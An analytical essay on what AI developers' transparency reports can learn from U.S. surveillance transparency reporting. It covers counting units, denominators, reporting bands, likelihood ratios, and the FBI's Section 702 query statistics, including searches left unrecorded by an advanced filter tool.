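# What AI Developers' Transparency Reports Can Learn from Surveillance Transparency Reports

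## What are transparency reports, and when can a reader learn anything from one?

A transparency report is a document in which an organisation publishes information about activity that outsiders cannot observe. Most are aggregate reports, which give totals for a year or half-year and leave out individual cases. The U.S. government has reported figures on foreign-intelligence surveillance since the end of the 1970s, and internet companies began publishing their own in 2010. AI developers started later and publish both totals and long documents about single models.

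### Surveillance reports

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) requires the oldest series of transparency reports. Under FISA, the government applies to a special court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, for permission to wiretap for intelligence purposes, and the Attorney General sends Congress a yearly letter with the numbers. The letter for 1979, the first year, was three sentences long. Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti reported that the government had made 199 applications and that the court had issued 207 orders and had modified or denied none, but he did not explain why there were more orders than applications.

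Congress rewrote the reporting provision in 2018. The version in the U.S. Code, *Report of electronic surveillance* (2019), requires the Attorney General to publish each letter within seven days unless national security prevents it. The Attorney General must also give the number of targeted U.S. persons (citizens and permanent residents) in a reporting band, a range such as 0–499, instead of an exact number. In its letter for 2025, the Justice Department (2026) reported 254 final applications and between 500 and 999 targets of electronic surveillance.

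Companies began reporting on the government demands they received. In April 2010 Google (2010) launched a tool that showed, country by country, how many demands for user data or for the removal of content it had received in the second half of 2009, and it promised an update every six months. It also gave the number of removal demands it had refused, but said it could not yet do the same for user data in a useful way. A year later it was able to. *Google's Transparency Tool Exposes Government Demands for Personal Information*, by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), reports that Google received more than 14,000 requests for user data worldwide from July to December 2010, including 4,601 from the United States, where it complied with 94 percent.

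The intelligence agencies followed in June 2014, a year after leaks revealed the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, released its first yearly statistics on the use of surveillance powers. The Next Web's *US government publishes its first ever NSA transparency report via Tumblr* (2014) lists 1,767 FISA orders, 178 applications for business records and 19,212 national security letters, which are FBI demands for customer records that need no judge's approval. The USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 made this reporting mandatory, though ODNI later pointed out that it had already been publishing many of the required statistics. The U.S. Code now specifies which figures must be published each April.

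The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) is the thirteenth in the series. It estimates that 349,823 foreigners were targeted in 2025 under Section 702, the part of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act that covers non-Americans abroad, up from 291,824 the year before. *ODNI Declassifies Data on Frequency of Surveillance*, from the Federation of American Scientists, objected that the first edition gave readers a rough sense of scale but didn't show how much of the surveillance rested on mistaken information or how much of it produced useful intelligence, and that objection still applies.

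### Reports by AI developers

In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the debate about the harms of AI was happening in a "data vacuum". Nobody outside the companies knew how many people used chatbots to diagnose themselves, or how often the answers were wrong. Researchers can study social media because much of it is public, but they cannot see other people's chatbot conversations.

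Social media companies already published reports on harmful content, and Narayanan and Kapoor wanted AI companies to do the same. For each category of harmful output, a company would explain how it defines and detects the harm and report how often it occurred during the reporting period. It would also describe its enforcement and safety filters and analyse whether they work. The categories would include harm that users do to others, such as deepfakes, and harm to users who trust wrong medical or legal answers. They would also include output that is bad in itself and that nobody asked for, such as the sexualised avatars that the app Lensa made from women's selfies.

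Narayanan and Kapoor granted that no company could afford to examine every conversation, but estimating how often something happens takes only a small sample, and software can do much of the sorting. They acknowledged that a classifier can flag a conversation as medical, but an expert has to judge whether the advice was wrong. They also expected companies to resist for fear of embarrassment or of helping competitors, and thought lawmakers should compel the ones that held out. They saw no feasible way to report on open models that people run on their own machines, and would have made the firms that host such models responsible for reporting.

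The documents developers publish today only partly match this. A system card is a developer's document on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually published at release. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable ("frontier") models, requires a similar document and calls it a "transparency report". According to Brookings, it must summarise the model's capabilities, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments. All of this describes the model at release, and Narayanan and Kapoor complained that laboratory tests cannot show what happens once people use it.

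Enforcement statistics do concern use. They count the actions a company took under its own rules. In February 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began periodically publishing figures on bans, appeals, reversals, child-safety reports and government requests for data (Anthropic, 2025). For January to June 2026, it reported 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals (Anthropic, 2026). None of these figures measures how often harmful outputs occur, which was the central figure in the 2023 proposal.

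The part of the series on government requests is a surveillance report of the older kind. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received two demands for the content of conversations, covering eight accounts. It reports the number of national-security demands it received for 2024 as "0–99".

Incident reports describe particular events. Anthropic released one on 10 September 2026 about misuse that its staff disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from cyberattacks to biological research (The Next Web, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, 2026). The company decides what goes into such a report. But SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger.

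### Unit, denominator, coverage, record

Suppose a primary school tells parents that its nurse treated 12 injuries last term. The *counting unit* is whatever adds one to the total. Here it is an entry in the nurse's book, so two children who run into each other count as one injury or two depending on how the nurse writes it down. The *denominator* is the total to compare the 12 with, such as the number of pupils, since 12 injuries among 60 pupils is a much higher rate than 12 among 600. *Coverage* is the part of the real activity that the count includes. This count leaves out a child who breaks a wrist at football practice after the nurse has gone home. An *event-level record* would be the nurse's book without the names, giving the date, place and kind of injury for every entry. From it, a parent might notice that nine of the 12 injuries were falls from the same climbing frame, which the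 total didn't show even though it was accurate.

Even lawyers can report the same court's work differently because they use different counting units. For 2025, the Justice Department counted 254 final applications to the surveillance court, while the courts' administrative office counted 257 proposed ones. The totals are close, but the reported outcomes differ widely. The department reported that the court approved all 250 applications involving electronic surveillance and modified eight. The courts' office, which also counts applications for physical searches alone, reported that the court modified 82 proposed orders, denied 15 in part and denied three applications in full. The government can amend or withdraw a proposal after learning the court's objections, and the department counts only the final version it files.

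People are no easier to count. In ODNI's *Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Authorities* (2014), a Section 702 target with three email accounts counts once if the agencies know that the accounts belong to the same user, and three times if they don't. The law firm ZwillGen complained in *Clear as Mud* (2014) that such choices made the government's figures hard to interpret and even harder to compare with the companies' figures.

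The newest figure from an AI developer lacks a denominator. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals" in the third quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown, and Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that it gave no baseline. Regular reports are due to begin in early 2027. The change in Anthropic's ban totals is hard to interpret for the same reason. The total rose nearly eightfold in six months, from the 1.45 million that Anthropic (2026) reported for the second half of 2025. Without the number of accounts that people opened or tried to open, a reader cannot tell whether the rise came from more abuse, more users or stricter detection.

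Google's tool omitted some government requests from the first day. Help Net Security's *Google shines a light on government requests* reported that the company left out countries with fewer than 30 requests in six months, so a country with no number could have sent anywhere from 0 to 29. The figures also covered only criminal investigations, because the law usually forbids disclosing national-security demands.

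California will hold event-level records of AI incidents. Each report must give the date and nature of the incident and state whether it involved the use of a frontier model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, and the public will get a yearly anonymised report instead. The Office of Emergency Services must begin issuing it by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

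### The detection test

A reader usually comes to a report with some worry in mind, and a figure can have a clear unit, a denominator and good coverage and still be no help with that worry. A published figure helps to detect a problem only if it would probably have looked different had the problem existed. As a ratio:

R = (chance of seeing this figure if the problem exists) ÷ (chance of seeing it if the problem does not exist)

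Statisticians call R a likelihood ratio. After reading the report, a reader should multiply the odds they previously gave the problem by R. If R is 1, the odds don't change. A large R should make the reader much more worried about the problem, and an R close to zero should make them much less worried.

Suppose a reader fears that a company's chatbot gives users workable help with fraud in one conversation in 1,000. If the company's safeguards work, the rate is one in 100,000. Before reading the company's transparency report, the reader puts the chance of the higher rate at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4.

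The company reports that it banned more than 100,000 accounts in six months. Most of its bans hit spammers who register in bulk, so it would very likely have reported such a number whether or not the problem exists. Suppose the chance is 95 percent if the problem exists and 90 percent if it does not. R is then 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so the number, though accurate, raises the reader's estimate only from 20 percent to 21 percent.

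Now suppose the company has reviewers read a random sample of 3,000 conversations and publishes how many included help with fraud. In the bad state, the reviewers should expect to find about three, and the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 95 percent. In the good state, that chance is 1 − 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 3 percent. If the company reports one or more, R is about 32, and the reader's probability of the bad state rises from 20 percent to 89 percent.

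If the company reports no fraudulent conversations, R is roughly 0.05 ÷ 0.97, or one twentieth, and the reader's suspicion falls from 20 percent to a little over 1 percent. The reader can reasonably feel reassured, because the same exercise could easily have come out badly for the company. But if the reviewers overlook half of the fraudulent conversations, the chance of a zero in the bad state rises from 5 to 22 percent, R rises to 0.23, and the suspicion falls only to about 5 percent. Unless the company also publishes a measure of its reviewers' accuracy, the reader can't tell which case applies.

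The yearly FISA letters are an example. On 2 May 2013, Aftergood (2013) wrote in *FISA Surveillance Applications Rose Slightly in 2012* that the latest total, 1,856 applications, did not "yield much substance" beyond an average of five a day. A month later, the bulk collection of telephone records became public. The total would have been much the same with or without that programme, so R was close to 1 for anyone worried about bulk collection. In 2014 FAS dismissed the whole series as "a facade of transparency". That seems slightly unfair, because a reader worried about a tenfold rise in applications for ordinary intelligence wiretaps would have seen such a rise in the letters. R therefore depends on both the figure and the problem the reader is worried about.

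The two counts for 2025 differ in the same way for a reader who suspects that the surveillance court approves whatever the government submits. The Justice Department's count would show a row of approvals whether the court was lax or strict, because the government can withdraw or repair weak proposals first. The courts' count could have supported the suspicion, but it shows that the court modified 82 proposed orders and denied three applications outright, which a court that never objected would be unlikely to do. How strongly this counts against the suspicion depends on whether the 82 changes were substantial or clerical, and the department's letter gives only their number.

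## What did surveillance reports count, and what did the units hide?

### Applications and orders

The oldest surveillance statistics count legal documents. Courts and ministries record these carefully, so the totals are usually right. But one document can authorise collecting a single person's records or a whole company's.

FISA's business-records provision lets the government ask the surveillance court for an order that makes a company hand over its files. In an April letter, the Department of Justice (2013) told Congress that the government had made 212 such applications in 2012. Aftergood noted that this was almost the same as the 205 made the year before. The court denied none of the 2012 applications but modified 200 of the proposed orders. It modified only 40 orders among 1,789 applications for electronic surveillance, so the business-records applications were evidently different in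 some way. The letter gave no reason for the changes, which could have been anything from strict limits on what the government could take to a standard clause about reporting back.

Judge Roger Vinson had signed a business-records order on 25 April 2013, five days before the date on that letter. It leaked in June, and the Washington Examiner's *Full text* (2013) reprints it. The order named no suspect and required Verizon Business Network Services to give the National Security Agency (NSA) "all call detail records" for calls within the United States or between the United States and abroad, every day until 19 July. These records show which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. According to FAS's *Government Gathers Phone Records of Verizon Customers*, the company was a Verizon subsidiary and the order covered its U.S. business customers, so it did not reach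 every Verizon subscriber.

The NSA was collecting nearly all the call records of certain telephone companies in this way, and the court renewed its permission about every 90 days. ODNI later explained that one application can lead to several orders for different companies. The whole programme may therefore have accounted for only four or five of the 212 applications.

By the time ODNI published its first statistics in June 2014, everyone knew about the programme, and the agencies still did not say how many people it affected. ODNI reported 178 business-records applications for 2013 and gave three figures under the heading "Estimated Number Affected":

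- 172 individuals, entities or foreign powers were the subject of an application about someone specific.
- The NSA had approved 423 selectors (identifiers such as phone numbers) for searches of the bulk telephone records.
- 248 known or presumed U.S. persons were the subject of such an application or of a search of records collected in bulk.

All three figures concern people the government was asking about. None includes people whose calls were only stored in the database, the group the public was worried about. ZwillGen complained that the government had "dodged the issue", since the number of people affected was presumably in the millions.

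ODNI's later reports include a better unit. A "unique identifier" is a phone number, email address or similar label that someone uses to communicate, and the count takes in both the target's identifiers and those of everyone in contact with them. ODNI gives the example of a man with three email accounts, each of which has exchanged messages with ten other addresses. If the court approves one application for his records, the statistics show one order, one target and 33 identifiers. The actual figures for business records have moved in opposite directions:

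| Business records (ODNI) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Estimated targets | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Estimated unique identifiers | 5,421 | 63,260 | 268,369 |

The number of identifiers rose nearly fiftyfold in two years, though a reader who saw only the orders would think that the government had almost stopped using this power. ODNI's general explanation is that both the number of identifiers a target uses and the number of other people's identifiers in contact with them can vary greatly from year to year. An identifier is not a person, and the count excludes phone numbers printed on shop receipts, but this is still the unit that a reader in 2013 needed. With bulk collection, a count of identifiers for 2012 would have run into the millions, and without it the count would probably have been far lower, so R in the detection test would have been very large.

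National security letters, the FBI's demands for customer records, show that the number of people affected can go unreported for practical reasons. For 2012, the Department of Justice reported 15,229 requests about 6,223 different U.S. persons, leaving out requests that sought only basic subscriber information. For 2013, ODNI included those requests and requests about foreigners, and reported 38,832 requests in 19,212 letters, but no number of people. It explained that the FBI had set up its systems to meet Congress's reporting requirements, which did not include a count of people. It added that people open accounts under false names, so the FBI often never learns who the subscriber is, a problem that different reporting requirements would not solve.

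### Section 702 orders

ODNI reports three Section 702 orders for 2025 and an estimated 349,823 targets. The numbers are so far apart because the court does not rule on individual targets. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send it *certifications*, which each describe a category of foreign intelligence, such as terrorism. They also send rules for choosing targets, searching the data and handling information about Americans. If the court approves the package, the agencies choose the targets themselves, and Justice Department lawyers review the NSA's choices afterwards.

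In February 2025 the court refused a new certification on drug trafficking because it wanted the NSA's and the CIA's rules to spell out the stricter legal standard for information about Americans. In March it renewed the certifications on terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and foreign governments in a single order. The government amended the rules for the drug trafficking certification, and the court approved them in April. ODNI counts refusals as well as approvals, so the drug trafficking certification accounted for two of the three orders in 2025. There were two orders in 2024.

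According to ODNI, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts every certification as a separate order, so the renewal in March counts as three orders in the Office's report and as one in ODNI's.

The number of Section 702 orders doesn't show the scale of surveillance. ODNI reported one order for 2013 and one for 2023, but the number of targets tripled over that period, from 89,138 to 268,590.

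With ordinary FISA surveillance, which needs a court order for each case, the number of orders can instead exceed the number of people. ODNI reported 1,767 of these orders and 1,144 targets for 2013, because every renewal counts as a new order. An order for surveillance of an American abroad, for instance, lasts at most 90 days, so a full year takes at least four orders. Amendments aren't counted, so if the FBI finds that a target has another email account and the court adds it to an existing order, the surveillance expands without changing the total.

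### Targets

A target is closer to what most readers have in mind, but it isn't always a person. ODNI defines it as a person, group or foreign power that uses a selector about which the government wants information. A group of 50 people can count as one target, and a person with several accounts counts more than once until the agencies link the accounts.

ODNI says this rule reduces the risk of understating how many people the agencies target. This is fair as far as individuals are concerned, and an agency that wanted a small number would have chosen a different rule. But the rule makes changes in the total harder to interpret. The total can rise because the agencies target more people or because the same people open more accounts, and it can fall because an analyst works out that four addresses belong to one person. ODNI does not publish the number of selectors, which would help separate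 these cases.

Such effects alone are unlikely to explain the growth since 2013, because the estimate has almost quadrupled. It has risen every year except 2020, when ODNI thinks the pandemic contributed to the fall. ODNI used essentially the same rule for linking selectors in 2014 and 2026, so readers can be fairly confident that the programme has grown a great deal, though not necessarily fourfold.

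### Americans' messages

The agencies may not use Section 702 to target Americans, so the target count includes none. But once the government targets a foreigner, it may collect all of that person's communications, including those with people in the United States. The official term for this is *incidental collection*. An arms dealer who writes only to his suppliers in Europe and a trade official who corresponds with hundreds of American companies would each add one to the target count, although surveillance of the trade official would collect far more messages from Americans.

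The last public figure for all Section 702 collection dates from 2011, when the programme collected more than 250 million "internet transactions" a year, a technical unit that corresponds only loosely to messages. Goitein (2026), who directs the national security programme at the Brennan Center for Justice and campaigns for tighter limits on Section 702, estimated in testimony to a Senate committee that the figure is now closer to one billion because the number of targets has grown so much. This extrapolation assumes that a target yields about as much today as in 2011. Scaling the 2011 figure in proportion to the growth in targets from 2013 to 2024 gives about 820 million.

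Another number in Goitein's testimony makes her estimate more believable. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found that the NSA acquired about 85 million transactions a year as of 2021 by scanning traffic on the internet's main cables. The board called this a small percentage of what the agency collected under Section 702. If "small" means a tenth or less, the total was at least about 850 million a year.

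The number of these communications that involve Americans is unknown. Goitein infers that it must be in the millions, which seems safe given how many Americans write to people abroad, but a reader cannot tell whether the share is 1 percent or 20 percent.

Members of Congress have asked for an estimate since May 2011, when Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall wrote to the inspectors general of the intelligence community and the NSA. According to Goitein, the intelligence community's inspector general replied in 2012 that producing an estimate would violate Americans' privacy. Privacy groups disputed this in 2015, and the Obama administration later agreed to provide a figure in early 2017. The Trump administration withdrew the promise that June, and Goitein reports that the Biden administration took a similar approach.

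The privacy objection has some basis, because an analyst checking whether a message involves an American might have to open a message that nobody would otherwise have read and look up the people in it. But a random sample of 3,000 messages would keep the intrusion to a tiny fraction of a collection that runs to hundreds of millions. The sampling error in the share of messages involving Americans would be at most about two percentage points either way. The agencies also deliberately search this material for named Americans. In 2025 the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center reported 7,724 search terms tied to U.S. persons, and the FBI counts its own searches separately.

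Deciding who is an American is a more serious difficulty, because an email address doesn't show its user's nationality. Any estimate would include error from guesswork as well as from sampling. But the agencies already make such guesses for their search statistics. ODNI explains that they apply presumptions when they don't know a person's status, and that its figures count both known and presumed U.S. persons. ODNI could publish an estimate on the same basis and state the presumptions.

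ODNI does publish figures on Americans at a later stage, when the NSA writes intelligence reports for other agencies. In 2025 the NSA issued 4,043 reports that drew on Section 702 and mentioned a U.S. person, by name or under a label such as "a named U.S. company". These figures are a poor substitute for an estimate of collection, because most collected messages presumably never appear in any report. The NSA also can't readily tell whether a mention came from Section 702 or from another source in the same report.

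When an agency asks for the name behind such a label and the NSA supplies it, officials call this *unmasking*. The number of unmasked identities rose from 12,873 in 2024 to 24,487 in 2025. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign hackers trying to break into critical infrastructure. A "U.S. person" can be a company, so many of these identities may have belonged to the hackers' intended victims. Without ODNI's explanation, readers could have mistaken the increase for growing government interest in Americans.

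### Reporting bands

Companies that receive national-security demands cannot publish the exact number. The USA FREEDOM Act lets them report in bands of 1,000, 500, 250 or 100. They can count national security letters and court orders separately in the two wider bands, but must combine them in the two narrower ones. Companies that use bands of 100 must also cover a full year and wait another year before publishing.

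Twitter tried to publish exact figures and sent the FBI a draft report in April 2014. The government refused to clear the numbers, so Twitter sued in October on free-speech grounds. A federal judge ruled for the government in 2020, an appeals court agreed in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024. The appeals judges accepted the government's argument that exact figures could help foreign adversaries work out which services the government was watching and when it changed focus.

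Anthropic uses the narrowest band, reporting 0–99 demands and 0–99 targeted accounts for 2024. Both bands would be true of a company that received no demands, 99 letters asking for customers' names, or a single order demanding every conversation in 99 accounts. The band on accounts is somewhat reassuring because it excludes an order that targeted thousands of users. It would be less reassuring about an order like Verizon's, which covered a great many customers without targeting any of them, but the law now forbids bulk collection under these powers.

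Anthropic may publish exact figures on other government requests, and these figures show how much detail a band hides. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic reported no demands for content or other data and no emergency requests. In the second half, it received 20 demands for non-content data, such as names and email addresses, concerning 55 accounts. If Anthropic had reported these demands in bands of 100, the entry for both half-years would have been "0–99 requests on 0–99 accounts", and readers could not have seen that demands had risen from zero to 20.

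The number of accounts also matters. The 20 requests covered almost three accounts each on average, but a reader who saw only the number of requests might assume that about 20 users were involved. The two demands for the content of conversations covered four accounts each on average. A surveillance report that gives only the number of requests doesn't show whether a typical request concerns one user or a hundred, and it makes the activity look smaller than it was.

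The third column of Anthropic's table shows the number of requests for which the company provided data. It did so for seven of the 20 requests for non-content data, but it does not say how many accounts those seven covered. If every request named at least one account and no account was named twice, the number is between 7 and 42. A column for accounts disclosed would give the exact number, and it's hard to see what harm it would do.

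The newer table also has a row for preservation requests, in which an agency asks the company to keep data while the agency seeks the legal papers to obtain it. There were seven such requests, covering 29 accounts. The table for the first half of 2025 has no such row, so a reader can't tell whether there were no preservation requests then or whether Anthropic had not yet begun to report them. The reader also can't add the 29 accounts to the 55, because the same account may appear in both rows.

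### The case for coarse units

The agencies give two main reasons for reporting as they do. ODNI says it often can't explain a rise or fall in the figures without revealing sensitive information, because many of the causes are secret. It also says that its counting method "does not change", which lets readers compare one year with the next.

Without a stable rule for counting targets, nobody could say with confidence that Section 702 surveillance had grown since 2013. But ODNI has sometimes changed its method. In 2014 it chose to report applications for business records instead of orders, and it now reports orders. More importantly, an agency can add a new series while continuing an old one. ODNI publishes unique identifiers alongside orders and targets without making the older figures less comparable.

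The argument from secrecy is stronger, especially for individual companies. Suppose a small email provider reports no national-security demands for three years and then reports exactly four. A foreign intelligence service with four agents using that provider would have good reason to move them to another. A national total wouldn't give that warning, because it doesn't show which provider to avoid. The government seems to accept this distinction, at least partly. The Attorney General may report the number of Americans targeted under ordinary FISA orders only as a band, yet ODNI puts it at 49 for 2025. If ODNI can safely publish the exact number, the band protects very little.

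An estimate of how many Americans' messages the agencies collect under Section 702 would also be a national figure. It would not identify a target, a company or a technique, and the surveillance court's figure of 250 million transactions is already public. Secrecy is therefore a weak reason for withholding the estimate. A better reason is that Americans are hard to recognise in practice.

The telephone programme is the hardest case because any number that informed the public about it would have disclosed the secret. A count of the people whose call records the NSA held in 2012 would have run into the millions, and publishing it would have revealed that the government was collecting records in bulk. The agencies could safely publish the number of applications, 212, only because readers could hardly infer from it that the programme existed. A better unit would not have solved this, because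 the underlying decision was whether a democracy should keep a programme of that size secret from its citizens. The public could not tell from the yearly letters that anyone had made that decision.

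## Why did the reported number of FBI searches fall from millions to thousands?

Once the agencies have collected foreigners' messages under Section 702, they can search them for information about Americans. An FBI agent enters a name, phone number or email address, and the system returns any collected message or record that matches. Officials call this a *U.S. person query*. It needs no warrant, and for years it has been the most disputed part of the programme.

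The FBI's published total fell from as many as 3.4 million in 2021 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Most of the fall is real, but the FBI changed its counting unit during this period, and its latest totals leave out searches that it never recorded.

| Year to the end of November | Searches, with repeats | Unique search terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | | 852,894 |
| 2021 | up to 3.4 million | 2,964,643 |
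| 2022 | about 200,000 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | | 57,094 |
| 2024 | | 5,518 |
| 2025 | | 7,413 |

The figures that include repeats come from Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, whose authors work at the Brennan Center and want Congress to require a warrant for these searches. The 2025 figure for unique terms comes from ODNI, and the others come from the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). The FBI began removing repeats with its 2022 figures, so the 2020 and 2021 numbers in the last column are apparently later recounts.

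### Searches, terms and people

ODNI illustrates the new unit, unique search terms, with an invented example. Agents search for johndoe@XYZprovider three times, johndoe@123company once and marydoe@XYZprovider twice. The statistics count three terms, although the agents made six searches and, if both John Doe addresses belong to the same man, looked up two people. Readers therefore can't learn from the reported figure how often agents look through Americans' messages or how many Americans they look up.

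The government could publish the number of searches as well. If NSA analysts search metadata (records of who contacted whom and when) for the same phone number 15 times, ODNI already counts 15 searches. The Justice Department also has such a count for the FBI. Its lawyers reviewed about 9,089 searches, including repeats, that agents had labelled as U.S. person queries between 20 April 2024 and 20 April 2025.

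The change in counting explains only part of the fall. The number of unique terms, which is the new unit, fell by 52 percent, from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023. Just Security compares the 2023 figure with the 200,000 reported for 2022 in the old unit, a drop of 71 percent, and mentions only the change in counting as a reason. The new unit accounts for a little over half of that apparent drop of 143,000. It accounts for none of the fall from 57,094 to 5,518, because both figures count unique terms.

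The number of Americans whom the FBI searched for may be much lower than the number of terms. ODNI points out that one person can have ten terms, such as a name, a passport number, a phone number and several email addresses. It is therefore a mistake to treat the new figure as an approximate count of people, as Just Security does.

Some of the terms counted as U.S. person queries don't refer to Americans. When many searches share a justification, the FBI has a tool that can run them together as a *batch job*. If a batch contains 50 terms and one of them belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50 as U.S. person queries, partly so that the rules protecting Americans apply to the whole batch. This is a sensible precaution, but it inflates the total, and removing repeats doesn't correct it because the 49 foreign terms are all different.

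The size of this effect is unknown. For 2025, ODNI reports 3,486 approved queries that used the batch tool, against a total of 7,413 unique terms. At most, a little under half of the total came from batches, and ODNI does not say how many of those terms belonged to Americans. Batches probably distorted the earlier totals more, because agents ran some very large ones in those years. In one case, which the Justice Department found broke the rules, agents searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, over three times the FBI's total for 2024.

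### The default setting

The total in the last column of the table fell 96 percent from 2021 to 2022, from about three million, partly because the 2021 total was unusually high. It had more than tripled from 2020, and the Inspector General attributes the vast majority of that increase to batch jobs in a single investigation of foreign hackers who were trying to break into U.S. infrastructure. From 2020 to 2022, the total still fell 86 percent, from about 850,000.

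In June and August 2021 the FBI also changed its two main search systems so that a search covered Section 702 data only if the agent opted in. Both systems had previously included that data unless the agent opted out, and one of them let an agent search many FBI databases at once. FBI witnesses told the Inspector General that the designers had chosen the old default to reduce the risk of missing a threat. Under that default, agents who were looking for something else searched Americans' messages without meaning to or even knowing it.

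Suppose an agent looks up a witness in an ordinary fraud case. Before the change, the lookup could add one to the count of U.S. person queries. Afterwards, it added nothing unless the agent chose to include the data. The 96 percent fall in 2022 therefore doesn't mean that agents looked up 96 percent fewer Americans. The change still improved privacy, because the system no longer pulled up a witness's emails to a foreign target by accident.

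In June 2021 the FBI also began requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches. Because this rule and the new default began at almost the same time, the yearly totals cannot show how much each contributed to the drop. Monthly figures for each system might, because the FBI changed the default in one system two months before the other.

### Approvals and paperwork

The FBI continued to tighten its rules. In autumn 2021 it began requiring agents to explain in their own words why a search for an American was justified, because the surveillance court doubted that choosing a reason from a menu was enough. In March 2022 it began requiring the deputy director's approval for searches for politicians and journalists. In June 2023 it introduced penalties for agents who repeatedly broke the rules through negligence. In September 2023 it removed surveillance data from the system that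 searched many databases at once, and extended the requirement for a lawyer's approval to every batch of searches, whatever its size.

In April 2024 Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), which made many of these practices law. It also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for an American in advance, with an exception for threats to life, and required the Justice Department to audit every such search afterwards. With few exceptions, agents could no longer search the data solely to find evidence of a crime.

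The changes of September 2023 are a more likely main cause of the fall to 5,518 than RISAA, although politicians who defend Section 702 credit that law. The reporting year began on 1 December 2023, and the president signed RISAA on 20 April 2024. At the average rate for 2023, agents would have used about 22,000 unique terms between those dates. The total for the whole year was 5,518, so recorded searches must have dropped by at least three-quarters before the law took effect. RISAA may have kept the number down after that.

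The Inspector General states that the FBI, the Justice Department's overseers and his own office had not analysed why searches declined, and he offers only the impressions of people his staff interviewed. Some mentioned the lengthy approval form and "audit fatigue", and others said colleagues feared punishment, which they called "FISA jail". None of the interviewed agents and analysts who run searches said they were reluctant themselves. Several officials worried that agents had become too cautious and might miss a threat.

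A fall from 57,094 to 5,518 could mean that agents stopped making pointless searches or that they stopped making useful ones. For 2025, ODNI added figures on the purpose of searches, which help a little in telling which happened. Agents used an estimated 3,934 terms to search for Americans who were targets or subjects of an FBI investigation, and 786 mainly to protect the American concerned, such as a possible victim of hacking. These figures start in January 2025 and leave out cases in which the agent was unsure, so they don't cover the whole total.

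The 34 percent rise to 7,413 in 2025 is also less alarming than it looks, though ODNI understates it by calling it slight. Searches made to meet the government's duty to hand over evidence in court cases rose from 113 to 1,081. Those figures include repeats, so a reader cannot simply subtract them from the total. If there were few repeats, the increase in these searches would explain about half of the overall rise.

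### The advanced filter function

The main system that FBI agents use for Section 702 data has an "advanced filter function". An agent first brings up the communications connected with a case file or with a foreign target's email address or phone number. The filter then lists the "participants", the people who were in contact with the target. The agent can choose one of them, who may be an American, and see only that person's communications.

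The FBI didn't regard this as a search, which made some sense because the agent had already brought up the target's messages and could have found the American's by scrolling through them. But choosing one American from a list has much the same effect as typing in her name. The filter lets an agent go straight to just the six emails from a woman in Ohio, which the agent might otherwise never notice among a suspected smuggler's 5,000.

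The Justice Department's National Security Division oversees these searches. Its lawyers cannot log in to the system, but they sometimes watch agents use it during visits to field offices, and they have spotted several functions that led to violations. According to the Inspector General, the lawyers learned of the participants filter around August 2024 and promptly told the surveillance court. They then spent several months determining whether using the filter counted as a query, and concluded that it did.

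The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 on the Division's instructions. It switched the filter back on later that year, after rebuilding it so that the system logs each use as a query and prompts the user for the usual approval and justification.

The published totals come from the system's records. Before the rebuild, the system did not record when an agent used the filter, so the totals leave out those searches and nobody can count them now. The Division judged that most of them would probably have met the legal standard if the original search did, because the filter only narrowed its results. But agents who searched for Americans this way had probably not obtained the approval or written down the reasons that the law required.

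ODNI had reason to know about the gap when it published the 5,518 figure in spring 2025, because the Division had consulted ODNI during its inquiry and had given the court its final findings early that year. Yet Just Security reports that ODNI did not mention the missing searches. ODNI's section on query statistics for 2025 also omits the filter. It attributes the low total to technical and policy controls and to "individual caution", and describes the counting method in detail without warning that the records were incomplete. The public learned of the filter from a court opinion that ODNI released in September 2025 and from the Inspector General's review a month later.

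The gap also makes it hard to compare 2025 with 2024. When the 2025 reporting year began in December 2024, agents could still use the old filter without leaving a record. Then there was a period with no filter, followed by a period when the system counted filter use. Some of the rise to 7,413 may therefore come from counting searches that agents had already been making.

### How much could the missing searches change?

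According to the Just Security article, the true totals for 2024 and 2025 are unknown. This is plainly right about the exact numbers. The article also notes that nobody has said how long the filter was in use before August 2024, so earlier totals may be incomplete too.

A rough calculation shows how much of the decline use of the filter could explain. The Inspector General reports that between 1,500 and 2,500 people at the FBI searched Section 702 data in the year after RISAA. To raise the 2024 total to 2023's 57,094, each of them would have had to use the filter on about 20 to 35 different Americans that year, or two or three a month. That is a lot for a tool that many of them may never have used, but it is possible. To reach the 2021 level, each would have had to use it on well over a thousand, which is hard to believe.

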